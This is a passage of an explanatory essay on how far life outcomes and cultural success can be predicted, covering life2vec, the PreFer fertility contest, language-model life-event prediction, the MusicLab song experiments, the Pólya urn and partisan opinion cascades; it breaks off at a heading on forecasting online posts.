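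Bella's case shows why it is hard to tell whether a prediction failed because of chance or a missing measurement. A father's sudden death might come from a narrowing artery that a scan could have found when his daughter was nine, which we would call a missing measurement. It might also come from a driver who looked at her phone at the wrong moment. No survey can establish whether that is chance or just another missing measurement on a much larger scale.

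Some evidence suggests that unusual data can help. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays that people born in Britain in 1958 wrote as children. The essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or experts' assessments. Essays contain information that questionnaires didn't ask for, so some of the prediction error that looked irreducible in datasets without essays may have been reducible. But the study covers one generation in one country, and educational success is a very different outcome from eviction or a layoff.

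Yan and Rahal seem right that a thousand failed predictions would not show that the next kind of data will fail too. But that is no reason to expect success either. They write that "life trajectories may be trivial to predict in the future", which is possible, but they also accept that chance may play a large role and that some data may be impossible to collect.

Even if a major scientific advance revealed a person's exact risk of death, we would still know little about when she will die. *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, an article in the demography magazine N-IUSSP, cites a calculation that James Vaupel published in 1988. Vaupel assumed that people inherit their entire underlying risk of death from their parents, and found that this risk would explain only 2 to 5 percent of the variance in lifespan, because people with the same risk still die at very different ages. This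 doesn't prove that the limit is permanent, since each death has causes that someone might conceivably foresee.

The two groups disagree less than the word "irreducible" suggests. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error for a given set of variables and a given outcome, and say that changing either can reduce it. They also say that one outcome in one study can't show how predictable lives are in general. They expect most predictions of lives from survey data to be poor, except when the same outcome was measured earlier or the prediction covers a very short time. Speaking to Nautilus, Lundberg mainly warned against assuming that more computing power will make every outcome predictable. Yan and Rahal worry instead that people will give up on predictions that could one day help prevent harm.

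Lundberg's side can also reply that, for practical decisions, the limit that matters is how well anyone could predict from the data the adviser can actually get. A school counsellor has to advise a pupil this term, using his file and what he tells her. It doesn't help her that someone in 2060 might predict a pupil's grades from a blood sample and every message he has ever sent. Even if such data existed now, she might have no right to see them, and the pupil might be better off if she didn't.

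But that limit isn't fixed, because she can ask questions. If she sees Bella every term, she will hear about the death, and a few minutes' conversation might bring up Lola's neighbour. Learning these facts reduces irreducible error, as a better survey would. But she won't have data on a thousand other children with a neighbour like that, so she has to guess how much the neighbour matters, and her guess may be far off. Government registers, by contrast, cover millions of people but don't record who gets a child ready for school.

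## Do whole-population records and larger models predict lives better?

Registers contain less detail but cover many more people. A model trained on millions of people should have much less learning error than one trained on 2,121 families. The best-known attempt is life2vec, which Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained on Danish government records and described in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*. They contrasted their results with the Fragile Families Challenge and argued that data this detailed makes "accurate individual predictions" possible.

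### Turning records into sentences

Danish registers record every taxable payment a resident receives, with the job, industry and municipality, and every hospital contact, with its diagnosis. The researchers took the records from 2008 to 2015 for 3.25 million people aged 25 to 70 and turned each one into a short sentence in an artificial language of 2,043 words. A wage payment might become four words, for banking, the town of Køge, the 95th percentile of income and manager. A hospital visit became a diagnosis, a type of patient and a level of urgency. Each sentence also included the person's age and the date, and all of a person's sentences, in date order, represented their life.

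The researchers then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, which can relate any word in a sequence to any other. They hid some of the words in each life and trained the model to predict them from the rest. The researchers didn't specify that the 100 income levels were quantities, but the model learned to arrange all of them in the right order. After this general training, called pretraining, they fine-tuned the model by training it further on particular outcomes.

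The main task for life2vec was to estimate the chance that a person aged 35 to 65 would die within four years of 1 January 2016. It did not estimate when in that period the person would die, although the Technical University of Denmark's announcement, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023), claimed that such models can "even estimate the time of death".

### What life2vec's accuracy means

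The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.79 for life2vec. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths the model flagged and the share of survivors it didn't flag. Predicting survival for everyone scores 0.5. A benchmark that used only age and sex scored 0.56. A recurrent network, an older kind of neural network, scored 0.78 when trained on the same life-event sequences.

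The researchers prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On that measure, life2vec scored 0.41, the recurrent network 0.37, and a prediction from age and sex alone 0.06. Most of the improvement over age and sex therefore came from giving a neural network detailed records, and life2vec's transformer added a little more.

The model had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, but only roughly one in three of the people it flagged died. The published scores imply that about 8 percent of the 100,000 people in the test sample died, and that the model flagged about 70 percent of them and about 12 percent of the survivors.

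In a rich country, the share of people this age who die within four years is closer to 1 or 2 percent. If it is 15 in 1,000, the model, with the same error rates, would flag about 10 people who die and 118 who don't, so only about one flagged person in twelve would die. A higher cut-off would make the flags more reliable but miss more deaths.

The model was also worse at predicting deaths that came later in the four years. Savcisens and colleagues looked at the five deaths nearest to a group with very low predicted risk. Two were accidents, and the others were a brain tumour, a cervical cancer and a heart attack.

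On other outcomes, life2vec did less well. Its F1 for emigration was 0.13, compared with 0.11 for the recurrent network. It also predicted people's answers to ten questions about how outgoing they were, but clearly beat the recurrent network on only four.

Adding hospital records to employment records did improve life2vec's predictions of death, raising the Matthews coefficient from 0.32 to 0.41. But deaths in middle age often follow an illness that brought the person to hospital, and there is no equivalent record for a child's grades or a family's eviction. Life2vec also differs from the Challenge in outcome, ages, country and scoring, so we can't conclude from its results that similar records would have made the Challenge's predictions accurate.

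Cantrell and colleagues even list life2vec among studies that they say typically find low predictability. The list also includes a study by Badolato and colleagues on how long older Americans live, and one by Hastings and Parolin on the "birth lottery", the circumstances people are born into.

### A contest to predict births

A better way to compare old and new methods is to have them predict the same outcome from the same data. Sivak and colleagues did this in 2024 with a contest called PreFer (Predicting Fertility). Entrants used data through 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023.

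The contest had a survey phase and a register phase. The survey was the LISS panel, which has questioned Dutch households about topics including health and politics since 2007. The training file had more than 30,000 variables on 6,418 people, but the organisers knew the outcome for only 987 of them, mainly because many people had left the panel. The organisers held out data on another 395 people to test the models. In all, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 valid models.

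Teams could submit up to five times and saw their holdout scores after each round, so they could have tuned their models to those 395 people. To check for this, the organisers retrained the winning model on 25 other random splits of the data. The original score fell near the middle of the range.

The registers covered nearly 5.9 million people, about 4 million of them in the training data. They recorded taxes, jobs, education, benefits and housing, and identified people's relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. The organisers left out medical treatment and healthcare costs because these are sensitive. Twelve teams worked on the data in a secure computing environment and submitted 11 valid models.

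One team, Stork Oracle, won both phases with gradient-boosted decision trees. This well-established method builds many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The team hand-picked about 100 variables from the registers and 86 from the survey that it thought would matter for having children.

| Model | Data | Precision | Recall | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
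| Basic demographic facts | Registers | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Best model | Registers | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Basic demographic facts | Survey | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Stated intentions only | Survey | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Best model | Survey | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The demographic benchmark used age, sex, education, partnership status, whether the person had children and the age of the youngest. The best models had about three times its F1, but that overstates their skill because the benchmark flagged only people whose predicted chance of having a child was above 50 percent, whereas Stork Oracle tuned the cut-off of its register model to get the highest F1. R², which doesn't depend on a cut-off, still improved greatly for the registers, from 0.15 to 0.35.

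Births were also easier to predict than any outcome in the Fragile Families Challenge, where the best R² was 0.23. The birth forecast covered three years instead of six, and the people were mostly adults.

The register scores may be slightly too high. Statistics Netherlands, which runs the registers, infers which unmarried couples live together partly from the children they later have. Some of the 2020 records could therefore have reflected births in early 2021. When the organisers removed everyone this could have affected, the winner's F1 fell only from 0.59 to 0.58.

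### Did the small survey beat the registers?

The model trained on 987 survey respondents scored higher (0.76) than the model trained on 4 million people in the registers (0.59), but the scores are not directly comparable because births were more common among the survey cases.

This happened because some people left the panel. If someone reported a new baby in 2021 and then stopped answering, the organisers knew the outcome was "yes". If someone stopped answering without reporting a baby, the organisers couldn't tell whether that person had one later, so the outcome was missing. As a result, 22 percent of the survey cases had a child, compared with 15 percent in the registers, and a higher share tends to raise F1.

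The organisers could link the survey to the registers, so they looked up many of the missing outcomes. This gave them 1,688 people to train on, 15 percent of whom had a child. The winning survey model, retrained on this data, scored 0.68. The organisers then randomly removed people who had a child from the holdout data until they made up 15 percent of it too, and the score fell to 0.63. Because the holdout set was so small, the margin of error was wide, from 0.56 to 0.69, and included the register model's score of 0.59.

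They also tested both models on the survey's holdout cases. The average squared error was 0.09 for the survey model and 0.12 for the register model, a difference too large to attribute to chance in who was in the holdout data. But the survey model had an advantage because it was trained on members of the same panel, while the register model was trained on the whole population, including many people unlike those who agree to answer surveys for years.

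So predictions from the survey were probably more accurate than those from the registers, but by much less than it first appears. At the very least, the registers' predictions were not more accurate, even with a few thousand times as many training cases.

### Asking people what they plan

The survey's main advantage was its questions about people's plans, including whether they thought they would have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. A simple regression on the answers to these two questions had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38 percent of the submitted models beat it.

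Some of those births were already on the way, since one possible answer was that the respondent or her partner was pregnant, but the plans themselves clearly mattered too. Sivak and colleagues also tried predicting a child for everyone who hoped to have one within three years and for nobody else. This scored 0.62, slightly worse because people who hoped for a child in three years' time were less likely to have one than people who hoped for one sooner.

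When the organisers removed all the questions about plans from the winning survey model, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Another team's model, which could use every survey variable from 2017 to 2020, fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Thousands of facts about people's work, homes and relationships did not make up for the missing answers about their plans.

An adviser can find this out by asking, and the answer will often be better than anything in a government database. Asking works because people have some control over whether they have a child. Somebody who plans to have a baby next year will try to have one, so the plan predicts the outcome partly by helping to cause it. Few people plan to be evicted or laid off, so asking about plans would probably help much less in predicting those outcomes.

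### More people and more kinds of data

The organisers plotted learning curves, which show how a model's score changes as its training data grow, to see whether even more data would help. The winning register model had an F1 of 0.50 when trained on about as many people as the survey had, and 0.59 when trained on all 4 million, but the gains were tiny after about 100,000 people. The survey model's gains were also small after about 1,000 people, though the organisers could test it only up to 1,688.

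The flat curve suggests that this model had little learning error left to remove. It is weaker evidence about other models, because the winning register model used only about 100 variables, and one that used thousands might keep improving for longer. *More Data, Modest Gains*, a separate 2026 paper by Cantrell and others, describes the winning register model.

Combining models did not improve on the best single model either. The organisers tried averaging the teams' predictions, training new models on them, and adding variables from some models to others. In the register data, all five top models missed the same 21 percent of the people who had a child.

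They had slightly more success combining the two sources of data. They took the probability that the register model gave each survey respondent and added it to the survey model as one more variable. F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68. (The starting score was below 0.76 because they had to retrain the survey model on a different set of cases.)

To find out where the improvement came from, they first limited the register model to variables that the survey also had. Training it on up to 500,000 people didn't improve the survey model, but training it on about 4 million raised F1 to 0.65. Adding the rest of its variables raised F1 to 0.68. This suggests that both the extra people and the extra variables helped. But the holdout data contained fewer than 400 people, so a difference of two or three points reflects only a handful of people and could be luck.

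### Simulating the role of luck

Even perfect data on everyone's plans would not allow perfect predictions of who will have a child, because conceiving depends partly on luck. Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate how much this luck limits prediction by simulating a population in which nothing else was uncertain.

1. They drew people at random, with repeats, from 1,231 women in the survey, keeping each woman's age, whether she had a partner, and whether she wanted a child within three years.
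2. They gave each simulated woman a monthly chance of conceiving and an age at which she would become infertile, drawn from what medical studies have found.
3. If she had a partner and wanted a child, she began trying at once and kept trying. Each month, chance decided whether she conceived.
4. If she conceived, chance decided whether the pregnancy ended in a live birth, with odds that depended on her age.
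5. Women without partners had no children. Among women who had partners but didn't want a child, the researchers assigned a small number of births at random to represent failed contraception.
6. They fitted a regression to age, partnership and intention in part of this population and scored it on the rest.

The regression included every fact that mattered in the simulation except the outcomes of the chance events. Its score is therefore an upper limit on how well any model could predict, if the simulation's assumptions are right.

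The ceiling was high, largely because three years is a long time to try to conceive. To give birth within the period, a woman has to conceive in roughly the first 27 months. If she has a 15 percent chance each month of starting a pregnancy that ends in a birth, her chance of not giving birth in that time is 0.85 to the power of 27, or about 1 percent. If her monthly chance is only 5 percent, her chance of not giving birth is about 25 percent. So luck decides the outcome for some couples, but most who keep trying for three years will succeed.

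The ceiling on F1 depends on how many births result from random contraceptive failure, which no model could predict. About 17 percent of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of those parents used no contraception or used it incorrectly, and such births may be partly predictable. The researchers therefore tried a range of assumptions. If 1 percent of births come from random contraceptive failure, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If 17 percent do, it is 0.86 and 0.88.

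### The gap below the ceiling

The best models scored 0.76 and 0.59, well below even the lowest of these ceilings. To reach the ceilings, the survey model would have to identify between 83 and 99 percent of the people who had a child, up from 66 percent, without producing more false positives. Across all rounds of the survey phase, the teams raised that share by only 8 percentage points.

Missing information explains some of the gap. The registers didn't record people's plans, and neither source had genetic data or detailed medical records. Better methods might also make more accurate predictions from the data the teams had.

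The rest may come from other kinds of chance, which the simulation left out. It assumed that everyone who wanted a child had a willing partner for all three years, started trying immediately and never changed their mind. Real couples separate, fall ill, lose jobs or decide to wait, and many of these things happened after the data ended in 2020. The winning register model's results fit this explanation, since it predicted births in early 2021 better than later ones.

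Comparing the simulation with the real respondents gives a rough idea of how much these assumptions matter. Age, partnership and intention were enough for an F1 of at least 0.86 in the simulation, while taking intentions at face value gave 0.62 among the real respondents. Much of that difference presumably comes from people whose plans changed or fell through.

For this reason, Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate. But it could be higher, because they treated all differences in fertility between women of the same age as luck, and medical tests might predict some of them.

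The simulation therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from chance and how much from missing knowledge. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, suggest that the modest accuracy may reflect "the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". They may be right, but their contest better supports their conclusion that small samples are not the main problem.

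### Larger models

Two teams in PreFer's register phase used newer kinds of model. One built a transformer much like life2vec and pretrained it on about 19 million life sequences, which included information about people's parents and partners. The team finished after the deadline, with extra computing time, and reached an F1 of 0.57. The other team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, on "books of life", plain-text biographies of up to about three pages generated automatically from the registers. This model also reached 0.57, slightly below the decision trees' 0.59.

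The second 0.57, however, is weak evidence about language models. Each book included a short phrase giving the person's chance of having a child, as predicted by gradient-boosted trees. The team reports that this phrase accounted for most of the model's performance and that a version without it did worse. In another submission, the books contained the predictions of Stork Oracle's winning model, and the language model's F1 was 0.50, lower than those predictions had scored on their own.

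The language model was also tightly limited. The registers' secure environment has no internet access, so the team couldn't use the large commercial models that run on their owners' computers. Its own model was small by today's standards, and limits on memory and time kept the books short. Newer methods didn't beat decision trees in PreFer under these conditions, but that is little evidence of what a much larger model would do with everything in the registers.

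Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) got better results from a language model in *LifeSentence*. Using a long-running German survey of about 65,000 people, they wrote each person's life as a series of plain-text events, such as finishing an apprenticeship or getting divorced, and fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on these series. For the main test, they cut each series off at a random point and had the model predict the next event and the person's age when it happened.

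| Model | Right event | Right event and age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |
| Transformer trained only on the survey | 50.4% | 8.8% |

LifeSentence was only a little better than the trees at predicting what would happen next, but much better at predicting when. The transformer trained only on the survey got the fewest events right, so the sequence format can't explain LifeSentence's lead. Liu and colleagues credit the language model's earlier training on ordinary text. That training had taught it, for example, that apprenticeships lead to vocational certificates, so it didn't have to learn this from 65,000 lives.

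This is a real gain, but the task is easier in some ways than predicting a birth or a layoff. Many life events follow from the one before. For example, a model is credited with a correct prediction when it says that someone who has started military service will finish it, which almost certainly happens. The competing models often got even this wrong, which suggests they were not very strong baselines. Predicting the next event is also different from predicting whether a particular event will happen in the next three years. When LifeSentence was given an event that did happen later and had to predict the date, it was off by 4.2 years on average.

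The model outperformed its competitors by an especially wide margin on deaths. When the next event in a person's life was death, the model predicted it 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the trees. It missed the other 70 percent, usually by predicting a new diagnosis instead.

The German and Dutch results are compatible. Knowledge from ordinary text is most useful when there are too few cases to learn from, and decision trees can learn most of the same patterns directly from 4 million training cases. If so, language models should help most with small surveys that have detailed questions. PreFer's survey would have been a good test, but its submission system ran only on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that large language models generally need. The contest therefore couldn't show whether such a model would predict better than the trees when given people's own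 plans.

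## Why can nobody tell in advance which song will be a hit?

When a model fails to predict a birth or a school grade, the researchers may have lacked the right data. With songs, an experimenter can test this by offering the same songs to several similar crowds and seeing whether the same ones become popular each time. If they don't, better data about the songs would not have let her predict which one would become most popular in a particular crowd.

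Companies that sell music and books can badly misjudge what will sell. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, recall that eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on a first album by the singer Carly Hennessy, which sold 378 copies in three months. Some economists explain the size of hits by noting that a great song costs no more to hear than a mediocre one, so a slightly better song can take most of the market. But if hits were plainly better than other songs, experts should be able to pick them in advance.

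A Harry Potter fan could reply that the book had what readers wanted and the eight publishers failed to see it. To settle the argument, we would have to rerun history several times from the day of publication. The fan would be right if the book were a hit every time, but if it sometimes flopped, luck must have played a part.

### Eight copies of the same market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) reran history on a small scale. They built a website, MusicLab, where 14,341 visitors, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs and download any they liked for free.

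The researchers drew the bands at random from a music site and dropped any that had toured widely. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the remaining bands. The researchers also asked visitors about an invented band called Peter on Fire. About 14 percent claimed to have heard of it, roughly the same share as for real bands from the same pool.

Each visitor saw a menu of band names and song titles. Visitors clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and then decided whether to download it. The website assigned a fifth of the visitors at random to an independent condition, in which they saw only the names and titles. It assigned the rest at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, and visitors didn't know that other worlds existed. Each world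 had about 700 visitors, and the independent condition had about 1,400.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, which used new visitors, the songs in each world appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. This made popularity much harder to ignore, although some of the effect may have come simply from a song's position in the list.

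Having eight worlds let the researchers compare how the same song did in eight groups that differed only by chance. With a single world, they would have seen only that some songs did better than others.

### Measuring inequality, unpredictability and quality

All three of the paper's measures use market share, which is a song's downloads divided by all the downloads in its world.

For inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which is better known as a measure of income inequality:

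G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all ordered pairs of songs) ÷ (2 × number of songs)

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the market shares of two songs. G is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has all the downloads.

A song's unpredictability is the difference in its market share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds. The market's unpredictability is the average of this measure over the 48 songs.

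Salganik (2008), in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, explains the data files using the song "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky. In the eight worlds of the first experiment, visitors downloaded it 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 times. The average difference between two worlds was 13 downloads. A typical world had about 830 downloads in all, so the song's unpredictability was roughly 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points of market share.

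Some of that difference would have arisen even if nobody had seen what others chose, because two groups of 700 people never behave exactly alike. For a song with about 23 downloads per world, chance alone would produce an average difference of five or six downloads. To measure this chance variation across all the songs, the researchers randomly split the independent group into two halves of about 700 and compared each song's share of downloads in the two halves. They repeated this 1,000 times. To count as evidence of social influence, the differences between worlds had to be larger than the differences between these halves.

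The researchers defined a song's quality as its market share in the independent condition. That share measures what this particular audience chose when people decided alone, not artistic merit. Salganik and Watts later called it "appeal" instead.

### What happened in the eight worlds

Salganik and Watts report how the change of layout affected what people listened to and how unequal the results were.

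| | Experiment 1: random order | Experiment 2: sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality in the independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Every world was more unequal than the independent condition, and every world in the second experiment was more unequal than any in the first. The average Gini coefficient rose from about 0.34 in the first experiment to about 0.50 in the second, roughly the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

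Success was also less predictable under social influence. In both experiments, a song's share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Unpredictability was about 50 percent higher in the second experiment than in the first, but the evidence for that increase is weaker, since chance would produce one that large about 6 percent of the time.

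Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. Market share was least predictable for the best songs, because a good song might take a huge share in one world and a modest one in another. The middling songs had the least predictable ranks, because they could move up or down.

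Averaging a song's rank across worlds removed much of the luck. Its average rank across the eight worlds of the first experiment correlated at 0.93 with its average rank in the second. A record company would therefore have a good idea of which songs to back if it could release each one in a thousand parallel worlds, but it can release them in only one.

Salganik and Watts estimated how much market research would help an executive who had to predict every song's share in one world of the second experiment. If she guessed equal shares for all 48 songs, her errors would total 0.77, where 2 is the worst possible. If she instead used each song's share in the independent condition as her forecast, they would total 0.65, about 16 percent less.

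A forecaster who knew that influence exaggerates the differences between songs could probably do better than that, by giving the best songs larger shares than they had in the independent condition. But all eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of audience, so she would have to make the same forecast for each. Because the results differed, that forecast could not be right for all of them.

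### A different audience

The participants in both experiments were mostly young Americans, who may follow the crowd more than other people. Salganik and Watts therefore ran the experiment again with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated study. These people were older and less often American than the earlier participants, and more often male than those in the second experiment. They were enough for only two influence worlds and one independent group.

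Success was again more unequal and less predictable with social influence than without it. Inequality was about as high as in the second experiment, but unpredictability seemed lower. The researchers suspect this was because people in the influence worlds listened to 7.2 songs each on average, compared with 3.5 before, so fewer good songs went unnoticed. Knowing the independent shares also helped more here, reducing the forecaster's error by 38 percent.

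The new audience liked different songs. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment. With the new audience it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. The researchers tried using the results from a world in one experiment to predict those in the other, as a television executive might buy a show because it did well abroad. This reduced the error by 2 percent in one direction and increased it by 3 percent in the other. The researchers call these comparisons only suggestive. Even so, the choices of listeners from the same audience who chose alone were a much better guide than a song's success in the other experiment.

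### How luck accumulates

If people tend to choose what is already popular, a song that gets a few early downloads by luck will attract more listeners, and some of them will download it too. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage. The Pólya urn, a classic model in probability theory, shows how much uncertainty it can create.

Suppose two songs, A and B, start with one download each. Each new listener downloads one of them, with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to choose either. If she chooses A, it has two of the three downloads, so the second listener chooses A with a probability of 2/3. After two listeners, there are three possible results:

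- Both chose A: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- They chose one each: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3
- Both chose B: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

The results stay equally likely however many listeners there are. Suppose that k of n listeners choose A. To find the probability of this happening in a particular order, we multiply one fraction for each listener. The top numbers are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k for the listeners who choose A, and 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n − k for those who choose B. The bottom numbers are the total downloads so far, which run from 2 to n + 1. So every order has the same probability:

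k! × (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!

There are n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two expressions gives 1 ÷ (n + 1), which doesn't depend on k.

After 1,000 listeners, A is as likely to have gained 3 downloads as 500 or 997. As the number of listeners grows, A's final share of the downloads becomes equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. In about one run in five, one of these two identical songs ends up with more than 90 percent of the downloads. If the 1,000 listeners had chosen by tossing coins instead, A would have gained between 469 and 531 downloads in 19 runs out of 20.

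Before the first listener arrives, the best forecast of A's final share is 50 percent, and it is typically off by 29 percentage points. Waiting for early downloads makes the forecast much more accurate. If A has 70 of the first 100, its final share will probably be between 61 and 79 percent. Forecasters of online posts similarly watch the first few shares before predicting how far a post will spread.

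### More data would not have helped

The Fragile Families interviewers could have asked about the neighbour who got Lola ready for school, but in the urn example there is nothing more to ask about. The songs are identical and the forecaster knows the exact rule, so she has no learning error. All of her error is irreducible and comes from chance.

MusicLab is a less pure case, because people chose the songs and had reasons for their choices. Someone who knew the order in which all 700 visitors to a world would arrive, and how each would respond to every song and download count, could have predicted the result. But random assignment gave every world much the same mix of tastes. A company that surveys a million listeners can learn about that mix, but not who will arrive first or which of 48 unfamiliar titles will happen to catch that person's eye.

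Salganik and colleagues therefore suggest that experts fail to pick hits mainly because of how markets work, not because they are incompetent. They also point out that social influence makes a winner look obvious afterwards, because people in each world seem to agree about which songs are good and cannot see that people in other worlds agree on different ones.

### Can a crowd correct itself?

Listeners in the urn model have no tastes of their own, whereas real people usually give some weight to what they like. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that this difference matters because a worse song can keep its lead only if the next listener's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its current share. In the urn, the two are always equal, so nothing pulls the share back.

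In his example, only 15 percent of people would choose song A over song B on their own, but by chance 95 percent of the early choosers pick A. If the next group weighs its own taste and the crowd's choice equally, 55 percent of that group will choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75 percent. Later choosers then have less reason to follow the crowd, and A's share keeps falling until B leads.

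Van de Rijt found this pattern in several earlier experiments, including one with falsified download counts. In the oldest, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing others all give the same wrong answer. They gave that answer 37 percent of the time, which is often cited to show how easily people conform, but only 9 percent of the time when one of the others answered correctly. Since most people reject such an error even after hearing everyone before them make it, it won't last long in a crowd.

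He also reanalysed MusicLab. He split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the songs' ranking in each half matched their ranking in the independent condition. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order was the same. Averaging his figures over the eight worlds gives these results:

| | Earlier half | Later half | Later half with no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
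| Experiment 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Van de Rijt made the benchmark in the last column by drawing equally large samples of downloads from the independent condition. The match with quality improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, the later listeners chose almost as if nobody had influenced them. In the second, where influence was stronger, a clear gap remained, and he acknowledges that the experiments ended too early to show whether it would close.

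He therefore ran his own experiment with 5,068 people, who made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two pieces of music. He gave the less-liked option of each pair a fake early lead of about 93 percent. The first 100 people chose it about half the time, and later people chose it less. By the end, the better-liked option was ahead in all seven cases.

These results are good evidence that a list of download counts will not usually keep a disliked song at the top forever. But much of the original finding still stands. Van de Rijt doesn't dispute that influence made success more unequal, or that market shares varied from world to world. His claim is about which song eventually ranks higher, and it matters a great deal to a band whether it comes first with 5 percent of the market or with 25 percent.

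The correction can also take a long time. Suppose each listener gives a weight of w to a song's current share and 1 − w to taste. Each new download then closes, on average, a fraction (1 − w) ÷ n of the gap between the song's share and the share that taste alone would give it, where n is the number of downloads so far. Over many downloads, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − w)). If listeners weigh the crowd and their own taste equally, total downloads must quadruple to halve the gap. If they give the crowd a weight of 0.9, the total must grow about a thousandfold, and most songs will have left the charts by then. Van de Rijt himself says the correction may be slow enough for people to make or lose a lot of money in the meantime.

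His argument also requires that people can find the less popular option. In another version of his experiment, each participant saw only what two earlier people had chosen. If those two had made the same choice, the computer recorded it as the participant's choice too. The less popular option kept its lead in two of the seven cases. Radio playlists and shop shelves have a similar effect, because few people look for a song they have never heard of.

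Tastes may also change. Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025), in *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, propose that influence can widen the range of things a person chooses, which breaks the link between what people liked at first and what becomes popular. They tested the effect on individuals by estimating how Spotify users influence one another's listening, and used simulations to explore the effect on a whole population. If they are right, the tastes that a market is supposed to return to will have changed in the meantime.

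### Political opinions in parallel worlds

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, used parallel worlds to study why American political parties hold the combinations of opinions they do. They chose topics on which the parties had few settled positions, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies, and asked 2,271 Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on these topics.

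The researchers randomly assigned people to ten worlds. In two, participants answered without any information about others. In the other eight, they could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with the statement, which appeared in blue if that party was the Democrats and red if it was the Republicans.

In the two independent worlds, the parties didn't differ significantly on any statement. Influence more than doubled the average gap between them, but on 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree changed from one world to another. In 20 percent of comparisons between two worlds, the majorities of both parties had swapped sides. Someone who saw only one of these worlds might well have concluded that its parties disagreed for deep ideological reasons.

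The first ten people to respond to a statement had a large effect. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the independent worlds predicted the later gap much less well, with a correlation of 0.18 (the paper gives 0.43 elsewhere).

A second experiment with 2,310 people offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would agree more. The researchers expected this to strengthen influence, but influence weakened, apparently because the extra tasks made people think about the statements themselves. The independent worlds then became the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.69, against 0.42 for the first ten people. So opinions became hard to predict only where influence was strong compared with the parties' existing leanings. The results are weak evidence about abortion or gun control, because most Americans have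 known their party's position on those issues for decades.

Macy and colleagues also looked for the self-correction that van de Rijt had described. They compared the first, middle and last thirds of their participants and found no sign that the worlds were becoming more alike. They attributed this to participants seeing only which party was ahead, not by how much. A few dissenters therefore didn't change what the next person saw, and a party's position held as long as most of its members went along with it. In MusicLab, by contrast, every download of an unpopular song raised its count and made the next download of it a little more likely.

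The researchers designed the display this way partly to keep early leads from fading, so it is unsurprising that the leads lasted. But they reasonably argue that the display is closer to ordinary life. Most people know which party supports a policy, but few could say whether 55 or 90 percent of the party's voters back it.

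## Does watching a post spread make its success predictable?

In the urn model, nobody could tell beforehand which of two identical songs would win, but the first hundred downloads gave a good idea of the result. Similarly, forecasters can predict an online post's success before anyone shares it, or watch it spread for a while and predict the rest. Researchers sometimes call the second approach "peeking", and it usually gives much better scores. They describe both approaches as predicting "cascades", meaning a post and all the resharing that follows from it.

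### Forecasts before the first share

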